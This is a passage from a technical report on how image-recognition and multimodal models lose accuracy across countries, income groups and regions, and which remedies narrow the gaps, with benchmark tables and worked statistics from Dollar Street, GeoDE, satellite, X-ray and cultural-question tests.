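The average rate for the three other shifts is 2.7 times the rate for Dollar Street. Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2024) give the same figures in the later version of the study, *Does Progress on Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Performance on Crowdsourced, Global Data?*

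However, the table of progress rates does not include ImageNet-C, so the study does not show that progress on Dollar Street was slower than on corruptions. It shows only that progress was slower than on some other natural shifts, such as drawings, renditions and ObjectNet's unusual viewpoints. The 2023 version gives an ImageNet-C score for only one model, CLIP.

Pretraining contamination probably explains some of the fast progress on the other tests. The web images used to train CLIP include many drawings, which help on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R but not on photos of Nigerian kitchens.

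The labels may also have lowered scores on Dollar Street. For models trained on ImageNet, Richards and colleagues accepted only one ImageNet class for each Dollar Street label, and some of these matches were poor. If 40% of the photos showed something that no accepted class describes, even a perfect model could score no more than 60%, and the measured rate of progress would be 40% lower than the true rate. Retraining only a model's last layer on Dollar Street's own labels more than tripled its accuracy, which suggests that the original scores greatly understated what the model could recognise.

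GeoDE's classes are broader than ImageNet's, so up to 25 ImageNet classes count as correct for one GeoDE label. The total improvement on GeoDE was 33.5 points, close to the 37.7 points on ImageNet-V2. Richards and colleagues still conclude that progress on GeoDE lagged behind the standard tests, which is true of the three tests with drawings, renditions and unusual viewpoints.

Progress has also been slow on some shifts other than country shift. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested models with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% on six practical tasks, such as classifying images from wildlife cameras or satellites. On several tasks, models with higher ImageNet accuracy were not consistently better.

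*DINOv3* also reports figures for the earlier model DINOv2, which allows a small direct comparison between country shifts and corruptions. The table shows how much lower DINOv3's errors are than DINOv2's.

| Test | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean corruption error on ImageNet-C | 24.1% | 19.6% | 19% |
| Error rate on ordinary ImageNet photos | 12.7% | 11.6% | 9% |
| Error rate on African photos in Dollar Street | 26.0% | 23.3% | 10% |
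| Error rate on low-income homes in Dollar Street | 32.6% | 30.4% | 7% |

Errors on corrupted photos fell about twice as fast as errors on African photos. This supports the claim of slower progress, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Errors on African photos also fell slightly faster than errors on ordinary ImageNet photos, so corruption may be the unusual case.

### How a floor effect can widen a regional gap

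Richards and colleagues also found that better models often had larger regional gaps. On Dollar Street, the accuracy gap between Europe and Africa averaged 14.5 points for ResNets and was 17.0 points for the best CLIP model. Over the whole range of models, it grew from 5.4 to 19.1 points, because accuracy rose almost twice as fast in Europe as in Africa. Larger models and training sets did not narrow the gap. On average they seemed to widen it, but the error bars were too large to be sure.

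The gaps on GeoDE were smaller, averaging 5.0 points for ResNets, and did not widen as ImageNet accuracy rose. The smallest gap was 2.5 points, for a medium-sized version of DINOv2.

A widening gap does not necessarily mean that models are becoming more biased. A very weak model gets almost everything wrong everywhere, so its regional scores cannot differ much (a floor effect). If a weak model has 10% accuracy in one region and 6% in another, and a better model has 60% and 45%, the gap has grown from 4 points to 15.

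We can reduce the floor effect by comparing odds, which are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. For the weak model, the ratio between the two regions' odds is

(0.10/0.90) / (0.06/0.94) = 1.74.

For the better model, it is

(0.60/0.40) / (0.45/0.55) = 1.83.

By this measure, the disparity between the regions has hardly changed. Richards and colleagues' results on Dollar Street could partly reflect a floor effect, because many of their models had low accuracy there. Even a vision transformer that had 65.4% accuracy on GeoDE had only 23.5% on Dollar Street.

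The opposite happens near 100%, where scores have little room to rise. The table uses the regional accuracies in *DINOv3*, which also cover the older model SEERv2.

| Model | Africa | Europe | Gap | Odds ratio | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEERv2 | 65.9% | 85.6% | 19.7 points | 3.08 | 2.4 |
| DINOv2 | 74.0% | 89.7% | 15.7 points | 3.06 | 2.5 |
| DINOv3 | 76.7% | 90.7% | 14.0 points | 2.96 | 2.5 |

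The gap in percentage points shrank by more than a quarter, the odds ratio barely changed, and the ratio of error rates rose slightly. The same results could therefore support a claim that the disparity is shrinking, stable or growing. Accuracy in Africa rose with each model, which matters more to users there than any of these three measures.

Small changes in the gap also call for some caution. *DINOv2* (2023) reports that the model performed 25.7% worse in Africa than in Europe, while the figures for the same model in *DINOv3* imply a relative drop of 17.5%. The Dollar Street test in *DINOv2* used 16,073 photos from only 289 households.

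The same measurement problem arises with income. Mahbub and Biswas tested 27 ImageNet models on Dollar Street. Across these models, the STAMP score had a rank correlation of 0.873 with accuracy for high-income homes and 0.777 with accuracy for low-income homes. Models with higher scores also tended to have a larger accuracy gap between the two groups in percentage points, with a rank correlation of 0.752.

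The relative gap, however, showed no significant trend. For example, if accuracy rises from 40% to 80% in richer homes and from 30% to 60% in poorer ones, the gap doubles from 10 to 20 points, but accuracy in poorer homes is still three quarters of that in richer ones. The correlation between STAMP and the relative gap was −0.378, which narrowly misses the usual significance threshold for 27 models, so the relative gap may be slightly smaller for better models.

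Mahbub and Biswas's photos came from homes with incomes between $210 and $1,841 a month. Their results therefore leave out the poorest homes, where CLIP did worst in Nwatu and colleagues' study.

### Can a program generate the shift?

A short program can add any amount of fog or noise to any photo without changing the correct label, so corruptions are easy to test.

There is no similar program for turning a photo of a French kitchen into one of a typical kitchen in Burkina Faso. The program would need data on how often each kind of stove, pot and wall occurs there. Replacing a gas stove with an open fire might also change the correct label.

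Image generators can approximate a country shift, but the results need checking against real photos. Hall and colleagues compared generated images with photos from GeoDE and Dollar Street. With Dollar Street as the reference, adding the region to the prompt improved the results for Africa. They suggest this is partly because Dollar Street focuses on poor and remote homes. A generator that produces poor, remote homes when prompted with "Africa" would match that dataset well but would be a bad source of test images for Lagos or Nairobi.

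Naming a country instead of a region in the prompt improved most generators' results for Africa and West Asia, though GLIDE gained little for Africa. These generators date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But a developer would still need real photos from a country to check whether the generated ones are representative, and could test on those real photos instead.

A simple program can produce synthetic corruptions but not country shift. No simple program could have produced ImageNet-V2 or ObjectNet either, so this difference is not unique to country shift.

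### Several shifts at once

Adding noise to photos changes how each class looks, but not how often each class appears or what the labels mean. Using photos from another country can change all three, and can change objects' designs and surroundings at the same time.

Richards and colleagues (2023) list five types of shift for ImageNet-C, three for ObjectNet and "unlimited" for Dollar Street and GeoDE. "Unlimited" is a description rather than a count, but Dollar Street and GeoDE do contain more types of shift than the other two datasets.

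The African homes in Dollar Street are also poorer on average than the European ones. The 2024 version of Richards and colleagues' study therefore compares Europe and Africa within two of the dataset's income quartiles, using a small CLIP model:

| Income quartile | Europe | Africa | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 | 61.1% | 52.5% | 8.7 points |
| Q3 | 51.9% | 45.2% | 6.6 points |

These gaps show that the regional difference remains among homes in the same broad income group. The share of the overall gap that comes from income cannot be calculated, because the study does not report an overall gap for this model. Homes in the same quartile can also have quite different incomes.

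Country shifts have several causes at once, which mainly makes failures harder to diagnose. If a model does badly on photos with artificial fog, the developer knows that fog is the problem, but a low score in Nigeria could come from unfamiliar stoves, dark rooms or bad labels. The drop in accuracy is not necessarily larger when there are several causes. A change of country doubled the error rate in the storefront test, while the GeoDE gaps are only a few points.

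### Do remedies for corruption help?

AugMix and DeepAugment, which train a network on distorted photos, work very well on corruptions. Using both raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C by about 19 points in Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments. They did almost nothing for storefronts in France:

| Training | Error rate in North America | Error rate in France |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.2% | 56.7% |
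| AugMix | 26.6% | 55.4% |
| Speckle noise | 28.5% | 57.4% |
| DeepAugment | 30.5% | 59.1% |
| Style transfer | 29.9% | 59.3% |

AugMix was the only method that helped, and it reduced the error rate in France by just 1.3 points. DeepAugment made the network worse in both places. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest either that augmentation mainly stops networks from relying too much on texture, or that existing augmentations are not varied enough to imitate differences in architecture.

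Richards and colleagues tested a similar set of methods on household objects. Besides AugMix and DeepAugment, they included CutMix, which pastes part of one training photo into another; anti-aliasing, which makes a network less sensitive to small movements of the image; and a method that discourages reliance on texture. All the networks were ResNet-50s.

| Training | Regional gap in Dollar Street | Regional gap in GeoDE |
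|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.2 points | 5.0 points |
| AugMix | 14.2 points | 3.1 points |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 13.5 points | 5.2 points |
| Anti-aliasing | 13.5 points | 5.5 points |
| CutMix | 16.1 points | 4.4 points |
| Less reliance on texture | 16.2 points | 4.7 points |

Only AugMix narrowed both gaps; the other four methods each narrowed one and widened the other. Differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance with so few households. A smaller gap can also come from lower accuracy in Europe, so these figures do not prove that AugMix improved recognition in African homes.

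The texture method's result is surprising because reducing a network's reliance on texture had slightly helped with low-income photos in Gustafson and colleagues' study.

Better pretraining can reduce errors from both image corruption and country shift. DINOv3 made fewer errors than DINOv2 on corrupted photos, on African photos and on photos from low-income homes. Methods that distort the training photos mostly do not help with country shift, because they teach a network to ignore superficial changes but cannot add kinds of stove that are missing from those photos.

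### Would the two tests choose different models?

Country shift could have different causes from corruption and still favour the same models. Taori and colleagues' comparison of synthetic and natural shifts did not include geography, but Mahbub and Biswas's results give indirect evidence. Across the same 27 models, STAMP had a rank correlation of 0.940 with accuracy on Dollar Street and 0.905 with accuracy on ImageNet-C. Two rankings that both agree closely with a third cannot disagree much with each other. If the two correlations are a and b, the correlation between the two kinds of accuracy must be at least

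ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) = 0.851 − 0.145 ≈ 0.71.

A developer who chose among these 27 models by accuracy on corrupted photos would therefore usually get one that also does relatively well on Dollar Street. The main reason is probably that generally accurate models do better on both, since ImageNet accuracy alone had a rank correlation of 0.902 with accuracy on Dollar Street.

It is much less clear whether robustness to corruption helps predict Dollar Street accuracy once we know a model's ImageNet accuracy. After controlling for ImageNet accuracy, STAMP's correlations fall to 0.804 for Dollar Street and 0.662 for ImageNet-C. The same formula then gives a lower bound of only 0.09 for the correlation between the two tests, so the true correlation could be anywhere from negligible to very high.

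The case for treating country shift as distinct from corruption therefore rests on what changes in the images and which remedies work, rather than on how the two tests rank models. To settle how the rankings compare, researchers would need to measure effective robustness on ImageNet-C and on a country test for the same large set of current models. They should include poor homes, use labels that fit the objects, and report accuracy for each region as well as the gap.

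## Country shifts in satellite images, medicine and multimodal questions

Like models for household photos, models for satellite images and models that answer questions about images do much worse in some countries than in others. The lowest scores are not always in poor countries, and chest X-ray models sometimes do better on data from other countries than on data from their training country. Other factors usually change along with the country, as the table shows.

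| Task | Domain | Held out from training | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land use from satellite images | World region and period | Later years, but no region | The mix of buildings |
| Village wealth from satellite images | Country, split into urban and rural areas | Several African countries | Building materials, crops and climate |
| Findings in chest X-rays | Hospital or collection | Every collection except one | Scanners, patients and labels |
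| Questions about everyday culture | Country or region | Unknown | Language and the knowledge required |
| Civil-service exam questions | Country or region | Unknown | Script, page layout and difficulty |

### Land use by region and year

FMoW (Functional Map of the World) is one of two satellite datasets in WILDS. Models sort images into 62 kinds of building and land use. The training set has 76,863 images from before 2013, and the main test set has 22,108 images from 2016 onwards. Both sets cover all five world regions, so the test holds out years rather than countries. The main score is accuracy in the region where the model does worst.

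Koh and colleagues trained a network with ERM and tested it on new locations from both periods:

| Region | Before 2013 | From 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% |
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% |

A shortage of African training images cannot fully explain the 32.3% accuracy for Africa. The same network did better in Africa than in Europe on images from before 2013, and accuracy stayed highest of the five regions in Oceania, which also had few training images.

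Koh and colleagues suggest that African infrastructure is more distinctive and may have changed faster. They also found that the African images show far more single homes and fewer recreational facilities than images from elsewhere. That difference could explain the fall in accuracy only if it grew after 2013. A new satellite sensor began operating in 2014, but accuracy declined gradually rather than dropping that year.

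When half of the training images came from after 2013, with the total number unchanged, accuracy in the worst region rose from 32.3% to 48.6%, while average accuracy rose only from 53.0% to 57.4%. CORAL, IRM and group DRO all did slightly worse than ERM in Africa, but they treated years as domains, so they were not set up to reduce differences between regions.

*OT on the Map* uses only FMoW images from 2016 and 2017 to study country shift separately from change over time. It treats the 25 countries or regions with the most training images as separate domains, because a continent contains too much variety to be one domain. This selection leaves out the countries with the fewest images.

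*Chaos Is a LADDER* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to use the differences between domains instead of removing them. It trains a separate classifier for each training domain, then compares the general style of unlabelled images from the new domain with that of each training domain. Classifiers from more similar domains get more weight. A classifier's weight is proportional to exp(−d/τ), where d is the distance between the two domains' styles and τ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. With τ = 1, two classifiers at distances of 1 and 2 get weights of 73% and 27%.

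The method raised overall accuracy and average accuracy across groups on FMoW. The group average can rise without any improvement in Africa, so these results do not show that the method solves the problem of low accuracy in the worst region. The method also relies on similar-looking domains having similar labelling rules.

### Wealth in African countries missing from training

PovertyMap, the other satellite dataset in WILDS, does hold out countries. Its models estimate a village's average wealth from satellite images, including one of its lights at night. The dataset covers 19,669 villages in 23 African countries, and the correct wealth figures come from surveys of what households own. Koh and colleagues trained on 13 or 14 countries at a time and tested on four or five others, then repeated this with different countries.

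The score is the correlation between predicted and actual wealth:

| Villages | New villages in training countries | Villages in held-out countries |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Urban | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Rural | 0.57 | 0.46 |

The overall correlation fell only slightly in new countries, but it hides a larger problem with ranking places within urban and rural areas. Urban areas are usually richer, so a model can get a high score by telling towns from countryside. Suppose half of the places are urban, wealth has a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and the urban average is 2 higher. A model that only separates urban from rural places then has an overall correlation of 0.71, although it cannot rank the places within either group. An aid agency that wants to find the poorest rural villages should look at the rural correlation.

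When the same number of training images came from all 23 countries, the rural correlation in the previously held-out countries rose to 0.60, so their earlier, lower score was not only due to those countries being harder. Part of the improvement may come from memorisation, because images of neighbouring villages can overlap.

The same feature in a satellite image can also mean different things in different countries. Metal roofs indicate richer households than thatched ones in Kenya and Uganda, but Koh and colleagues warn that they might indicate poorer households elsewhere. Such a difference would be concept shift, and training on more images of Kenyan roofs would not correct for it.

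A newer model, Tempov, transfers better, at least for ranking villages. Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring*. Tempov learned from three million pairs of unlabelled satellite images before being fine-tuned on survey data. Each pair shows one place in two seasons, so that the model learns to ignore seasonal changes. In tests covering 34 African countries, the squared correlation was 0.68 when the training data included the test country and above 0.65 when they did not.

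Tempov was less reliable at predicting absolute levels of wealth in a new country. Correlation does not measure this kind of error. If three villages have wealth scores of 1, 2 and 3 and a model predicts 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is perfect but every prediction is 2 too high. Such a model could be used to direct aid within one country but not to divide it between countries. The unlabelled images came from settlements around the world, so a country held out from the survey data was probably not new to the model.

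*Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts* (2025) tested a framework that models hidden domains in the data. It reports that the framework had the best worst-group results of the methods compared on both FMoW and PovertyMap, but PovertyMap's groups are urban and rural areas, not countries.

*Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (2026) tested a model fine-tuned on American fields against reference maps from three continents. Average accuracy fell as conditions became less like those in the training data, and it fell most for less common crops. The ranking of the results also depended on the accuracy measure. For example, a few land types dominate the Canadian scenes, so overall accuracy there is a poor measure of performance on rare crops. Different groups made the reference maps using different methods, so some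 of the decline may come from differences in the labels.

### Chest X-rays from Vietnam

A change of country has not always made chest X-ray models less accurate. In the Hanoi example at the start of the report, a network trained at the NIH had a higher average AUC in Vietnam than at the NIH.

Mahbub and Biswas tested 44 models, most of them trained on NIH data, on X-rays from Vietnam and the United States. The table shows how closely AUC on NIH data tracked AUC on each outside collection, with both rescaled.

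| Test collection | Country | Correlation with AUC at the NIH |
|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR | Vietnam | 0.796 |
| CheXpert | United States | 0.785 |
| MIMIC-CXR | United States | 0.832 |
| RSNA | United States | 0.450 |

A developer who chose a model by its NIH score would therefore have chosen about as well for Vietnam as for CheXpert or MIMIC-CXR. The exception was RSNA, an American collection that tests only for pneumonia, while the NIH score averages over 14 findings. This difference in labels weakened the correlation much more than the change of country did. The correlations describe how models rank, so they do not show how accurate any model would be in a Vietnamese clinic.

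The Vietnamese labels may also have made the test easier. Mahbub and Biswas used only labels on which the radiologists agreed unanimously, and tested the models on 5,685 of the 18,000 X-rays. If radiologists disagree mostly about difficult images, this removes many of the cases a model would get wrong. For example, a model that is right on 95% of clear X-rays and 70% of ambiguous ones would be right on only 78% of a collection in which a third of the X-rays are clear.

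### Separating equipment, patients and labels

Hospitals in different countries can have different scanners, patients and labelling rules, but so can two hospitals in one city. Data can also change without a change of country. Koh and colleagues cite a study in which a model performed worse after a switch between two electronic record systems, and they mention that COVID-19 changed the mix of chest X-rays.

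A model's usefulness can change with the share of patients who have the disease, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose a model detects 80% of patients who have a disease and wrongly flags 10% of those who do not. If 10% of patients have the disease, 47% of the flagged patients are ill. If only 1% have it, 7.5% are. For each ill patient it found, the second clinic would send many more healthy people for unnecessary tests, although the model's AUC could be identical at both.

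To find the causes of a drop, researchers could change one thing at a time. Suppose a model detects 80% of pneumonia cases at home and 60% abroad:

1. **Labels:** Ask one group of radiologists to relabel X-rays from both countries. If the rate abroad rises to 68%, differences in labelling explain 8 of the 20 points.
2. **Patients:** Compare patients of similar age and with equally severe disease. If the rate abroad then rises to 75%, the mix of patients explains another 7 points.
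3. **Equipment:** The last 5 points may come from the scanners. Testing X-rays of the same patients from both types of scanner would confirm this, although few patients should have an extra X-ray just for research.

The shares can depend on the order of the steps, because severe disease may be both easier to detect and easier to label.

A simpler check is to train a reference model on labelled data from the new site, as Kalluri and colleagues did with Asian photos. Zhang and colleagues trained one reference model only on the new site and another on all the sites together. Such models can show whether the new site's data are harder in themselves, but they cannot separate the effect of scanners from that of patients.

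### Questions about everyday culture

To answer a question about a photo, a multimodal model must recognise what the photo shows, retrieve the relevant fact and interpret the question. It may recognise flatbread but fail to retrieve the Ethiopian name, injera, or it may be able to retrieve the name but misinterpret a question in Amharic. Researchers cannot tell from a wrong answer alone which step failed.

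*BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on food, sport, family life and other everyday subjects in 16 countries and regions. It asked about the same facts in three ways, always in English and with four possible answers. Some questions named a region and asked, for example, which food people eat there. Others named the food and asked for the region. The rest also asked for the region, but showed a picture of the food instead of naming it. The table shows average accuracy for some of the regions.

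| Region | Region named, choose the item | Item named, choose the region | Item pictured, choose the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64.9% | 77.4% | 80.9% |
| China | 61.9% | 67.8% | 82.2% |
| South Korea | 58.6% | 67.0% | 78.2% |
| Ethiopia | 43.8% | 37.5% | 64.7% |
| Algeria | 50.7% | 36.8% | 53.3% |
| North Korea | 49.5% | 35.5% | 55.5% |

The regional pattern resembles the one for household photos, but the gap varies with the question. Models score 14 points higher for the United States than for Algeria when they choose an item, and 41 points higher when they choose a region from text.

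A bias towards well-known countries could explain part of this. Suppose a model can identify the correct answer to 40% of the questions about each region and otherwise picks the United States whenever it is an option. It gets every question about the United States right, but only 40% of the questions about other regions that list the United States as an option. The bias alone produces this 60-point gap. Researchers could look for it by counting how often models wrongly answer "United States".

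Pictures raised average accuracy from 52.0% to 69.8%, probably because they contain extra clues such as clothing or scenery. An image generator made all 4,916 pictures. Models scored on average only 1.7% lower on them than on real photos, but the pictures may still be less realistic for some regions. The best model, GPT-4o, answered 92.0% of the picture questions correctly, but it got both the picture question and the matching text question right only 60.8% of the time.

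### African questions with and without answer choices

*Afri-MCQA* (Tonja, Anand and colleagues, 2026) used mostly real photos and also varied the language. Native speakers of 15 African languages in 12 countries wrote roughly 7,500 questions about culturally relevant images, with each question in both English and the writer's own language.

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 78.7% of the English questions correctly when given four answers to choose from, but only 38% when it had to produce its own. Lucky guesses explain little of this 40-point drop. If the model could answer 72% of the questions without guessing and chose at random on the rest, it would score 79%, so guessing would add only about 7 points. A list of answers also helps a model that can identify the right word but not produce it, or that can rule out the alternatives. Open answers are also harder to score. Another AI model marked them,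 although human checks on a sample found broadly similar trends.

To separate language from cultural knowledge, Tonja and colleagues compared these results with results on a text-only test of general knowledge. All the scores in the table are for multiple-choice questions.

| Model | General, English | General, African languages | Cultural, English | Cultural, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
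| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.0% | 83.5% | 78.7% | 76.3% |
| Gemma 3n 4B | 62.2% | 37.6% | 55.2% | 41.5% |
| Qwen 2.5-Omni 7B | 73.8% | 36.1% | 49.8% | 31.3% |

Language is a serious problem for the two smaller models. Qwen's score on the cultural questions in African languages is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. When the questions were spoken, the Qwen models could rarely even identify the language, so their wrong answers are weak evidence about their knowledge of African culture.

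Tonja and colleagues conclude that language is the main limitation overall. This does not seem right for Gemini, which lost only 2.4 points on the cultural questions when the language changed. Its score of 38% on open questions in English must come mainly from difficulties with recognition, knowledge or recall. Naming the object in the question would help separate failures of recognition from gaps in knowledge.

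The test has no comparable questions about other continents, so it cannot measure how much worse the models do on Africa. The scores on both cultural tests are also for models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do considerably better.

### Low scores in a rich country

A low regional score does not prove that a region is underrepresented in the training data. *EuraGovExam* (Kim, Gil and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on more than 8,000 scanned questions from civil-service exams. The models received each question only as an image, in its original language and layout.

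| Model | Taiwan | European Union | South Korea | India | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 28 models | 57% | 52% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 94.8% | 83.9% | 91.2% | 68.4% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.7% | 68.1% | 73.1% | 53.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.5% | 88.1% | 91.1% | 69.2% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.5% | 92.8% | 75.3% | 68.9% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 73.3% | 54.4% | 14.0% | 13.0% | 7.1% |

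Japan has the lowest average, although it is a rich country with a great deal of text and images online. Kim and colleagues suggest that models struggle with vertical text, mixed scripts and the small pronunciation guides printed beside Japanese characters. The exams also differ in subject and difficulty. Of the 50 questions that every model got wrong, 30 came from India, possibly because its questions were harder.

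The scoring rules may also have affected the results. The test limits the length of each response and counts it as wrong if the final answer is not in the required format. Flash-Lite scored 7.1% on the Japanese questions, far below the 20% to 25% expected from guessing, so many of its answers were probably invalid rather than incorrect. Invalid answers might also help to explain why Gemini 3 Pro scored about 30% on the Japanese questions when the older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.6%. A shortage of Japanese training data for the newer model is a much less likely reason.

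Kim and colleagues propose giving models the extracted text alongside the image, or translating the questions into English. If the Japanese score rose sharply with the extracted text, the main problem would be reading the page. If it rose only after translation, the main problem would be the language. Comparing the models' scores with those of human candidates would show whether one country's exam is harder.

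Models can perform worst on the groups with the most training data. Koh and colleagues tested models that predicted whether a person stopped by New York police on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. Accuracy was lowest for Black and Hispanic people, who made up more than 90% of the stops. Training models specifically on the groups and locations with the worst results did not reduce the gap, probably because biased policing had made those data noisier.

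## Reducing accuracy gaps between countries

A developer can try to improve a model's accuracy in a new country with no photos from there, with unlabelled photos, with a small labelled set or with a large new training collection. Distorting the training photos and using larger models did little to narrow the gaps, so the options in the table all add some information about other countries.

| Option | Data from the target countries | Is it domain generalisation? |
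|---|---|---|
| Prompts that describe local objects | None | Yes |
| Pretraining on web images from around the world | Captioned web images, but none collected for the task | Only as far as fine-tuning is concerned |
| Domain adaptation | Unlabelled photos | No |
| Retraining the last layer | Some labelled photos | Not for countries in the labelled set |
| A new training collection | Many labelled photos | Not for countries in the collection |

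A model trained on labelled photos from Kenya and Nigeria still faces a domain generalisation problem in Ghana.

### Describing local objects in words

CLIP classifies a photo by comparing it with a text for each class, so a developer can change the text instead of the model. In *Incorporating Geo-Diverse Knowledge into Prompting for Increased Geographical Robustness in Object Recognition* (2024), Buettner, Malakouti and colleagues asked the language model GPT-3 what each class of object looks like in each country. They turned each feature it listed into a prompt, such as one for a thatched roof. A class's score is the photo's average match with all the prompts for that class and country.

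The table shows accuracy on Dollar Street for one version of CLIP, averaged over classes.

| Prompt | Europe | Africa | Asia | Americas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class name | 64.3% | 46.9% | 53.9% | 60.1% |
| Class name and country | 63.9% | 49.6% | 55.7% | 59.3% |
| Class name and general description | 64.2% | 48.8% | 56.0% | 58.5% |
| Class name, country and local description | 65.5% | 50.8% | 56.0% | 59.7% |

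The most detailed prompts raised accuracy in Africa by 3.9 points. General descriptions, which mention no country, account for about half of that gain and all of the gain in Asia. The gap between Europe and Africa fell only from 17.4 to 14.7 points.

This method needs no photos or training, but it does need the country each photo comes from. The descriptions can also be stereotyped. GPT-3's descriptions included mud mostly for African homes, which would not help with a flat in Lagos. Newer language models may describe local objects better.

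Buettner and colleagues also trained prompts on European photos, with 16 photos per class. They replaced the opening words of the prompt with four lists of numbers that training can adjust, and minimised

classification loss + λ · [1 − (1/N) Σ cos(w_c, k_c)].

Here N is the number of classes, w_c is CLIP's representation of the trained prompt for class c, and k_c is the average of CLIP's representations of local descriptions of that class in 49 countries outside Europe. The penalty stops the prompts from fitting European objects too closely.

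Accuracy in Africa rose from 46.9% without training to 57.2% with the penalty. Prompts trained without the penalty reached 53.9%, so most of the improvement came from training on European photos alone. This is probably because the prompts learned what the labels mean in Dollar Street, which helps on every continent.

The prompts trained with the penalty also did better than prompts trained on 12 photos per class from Africa, Asia and the Americas (1,140 photos in total). But the latter were trained without the penalty, so the comparison does not show that local photos are useless.

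### Pretraining on images from more countries

Many developers keep only web images with English captions for pretraining. *No Filter* measured the effect of this choice by training models on 10 billion examples each. Some models were trained only on images with English captions, while others were trained on images with captions in any language, translated into English.

| Test | English captions only | All captions, translated |
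|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| GeoDE | 91.8% | 92.8% |
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| Gap between richest and poorest homes in Dollar Street | 32.5 points | 27.4 points |

The accuracy gap between income groups narrowed by 5.1 points, although average accuracy on Dollar Street rose by only 1.4 points. Accuracy fell on photos from North America and Europe, so lower accuracy on photos from richer homes may explain part of the narrowing.

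Developers can avoid the loss on ImageNet by finishing training on English data. A model that trained on the worldwide data for five sixths of its training and on the English data for the rest had 70.3% accuracy on ImageNet and 45.9% on landmarks. It matched the English-only model on ImageNet and beat it by two points on landmarks, but lost most of the landmark gain from the worldwide data. Mixing the two kinds of data from the start worked about as well.

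The order of translation and filtering also matters. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) points out that the models used to filter web data often favour English, so the study translated the captions of 128 million web images before filtering them.

Work from 2025 supports using broader data but does not suggest that this will close the gap. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, found that many Western-centric tests stopped improving at that scale, while tests of cultural diversity gained more. They also found that filtering for quality with a model such as CLIP can reduce the diversity of the data. The multilingual image and text models in *SigLIP 2* (2025) still had accuracy gaps of 28 to 33 points between income groups in Dollar Street, at most 1.6 points smaller than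 those of matching models from the previous generation.

### Did data curation help DINOv2?

Richards and colleagues suggest that careful data selection explains why a medium-sized DINOv2 model had the smallest regional gap on GeoDE, at 2.5 points. This is possible, but the selection method gives little reason to expect a smaller gap. According to *DINOv2*, the developers picked 142 million images from 1.2 billion web images, mostly by looking for ones similar to those in ImageNet and other existing collections. They did not use any information about countries, and ImageNet's images are mostly Western.

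The medium-sized model also learned by imitating a much larger one, so the data was not the only difference between its training and that of other models. The developers also compared a model trained on their selected images with one trained on the same number of unselected images. Selection raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from 59.4% to 73.9%, but they did not compare the two models' accuracy by country. Evaluating both on GeoDE would be a much better test of Richards and colleagues' explanation. The model's gap on Dollar Street was still substantial.

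### Adapting to unlabelled photos

Prabhu and colleagues tested four domain adaptation methods on geographic shifts in two datasets. In Dollar Street, the labelled photos came from North America and Europe, and the target photos from Africa, Asia and South America. In GeoYFCC, the labelled photos came from North America, and the target photos from Asia, Australia and South America. Kalluri and colleagues tested eight methods on GeoNet, with labelled photos from the United States and unlabelled ones from Asia.

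| Training | Dollar Street | GeoYFCC | GeoNet scenes | GeoNet objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled source photos only | 54.7% | 42.9% | 36.3% | 37.0% |
| DANN | 54.8% | 42.6% | 29.6% | 32.9% |
| Best adaptation method | 58.7% | 45.2% | 34.7% | 36.7% |
| Labelled target photos | 67.7% | 56.8% | 49.6% | 60.4% |

On GeoNet, all eight methods did worse than a model trained without the Asian photos. Kalluri and colleagues used the settings recommended in each method's original paper, so better tuning might have helped. But some of these methods bring large gains on DomainNet, where the images differ in style.

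One likely cause is that class frequencies differ, which makes feature alignment risky. For example, railway stations are more common in the Asian photos and baseball stadiums in the American ones. Removing information about the country from the features may also not be a good aim. In *No Filter*, the models with worldwide pretraining were better at recognising objects, and their features made it easier to tell which country a photo came from.

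The best method on Dollar Street and GeoYFCC was a simple form of self-training:

1. Train a model on the labelled source photos.
2. Use it to predict labels for the target photos.
3. Keep the predictions with at least 90% confidence and treat them as correct.
4. Continue training on both sets of photos, while balancing the classes.

On Dollar Street, self-training closed 31% of the accuracy gap to a model trained on labelled target photos, and on GeoYFCC it closed 17%. The true shares may be higher, because the model trained on target labels also had more than twice as many labelled photos. But self-training used a slightly modified network, which may have contributed to its gain.

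Self-training can reinforce a model's mistakes. If a model confidently labels open fires as "barbecues", it will train on those wrong labels. Self-training therefore works best for objects that the model already recognises fairly well.

Self-training has also worked on GeoNet, in a task where some classes occur in only one region. *Self-training solutions for the ICCV 2023 GeoNet Challenge* (2023) describes the winning entry in a competition on this task. Adaptation raised the entry's score from 71.1% to 74.6%. The score combines accuracy on shared classes with success at spotting unfamiliar ones. The competition's baseline scored 53.6%, so most of the entry's lead came from a better starting model.

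### Retraining the last layer with local labels

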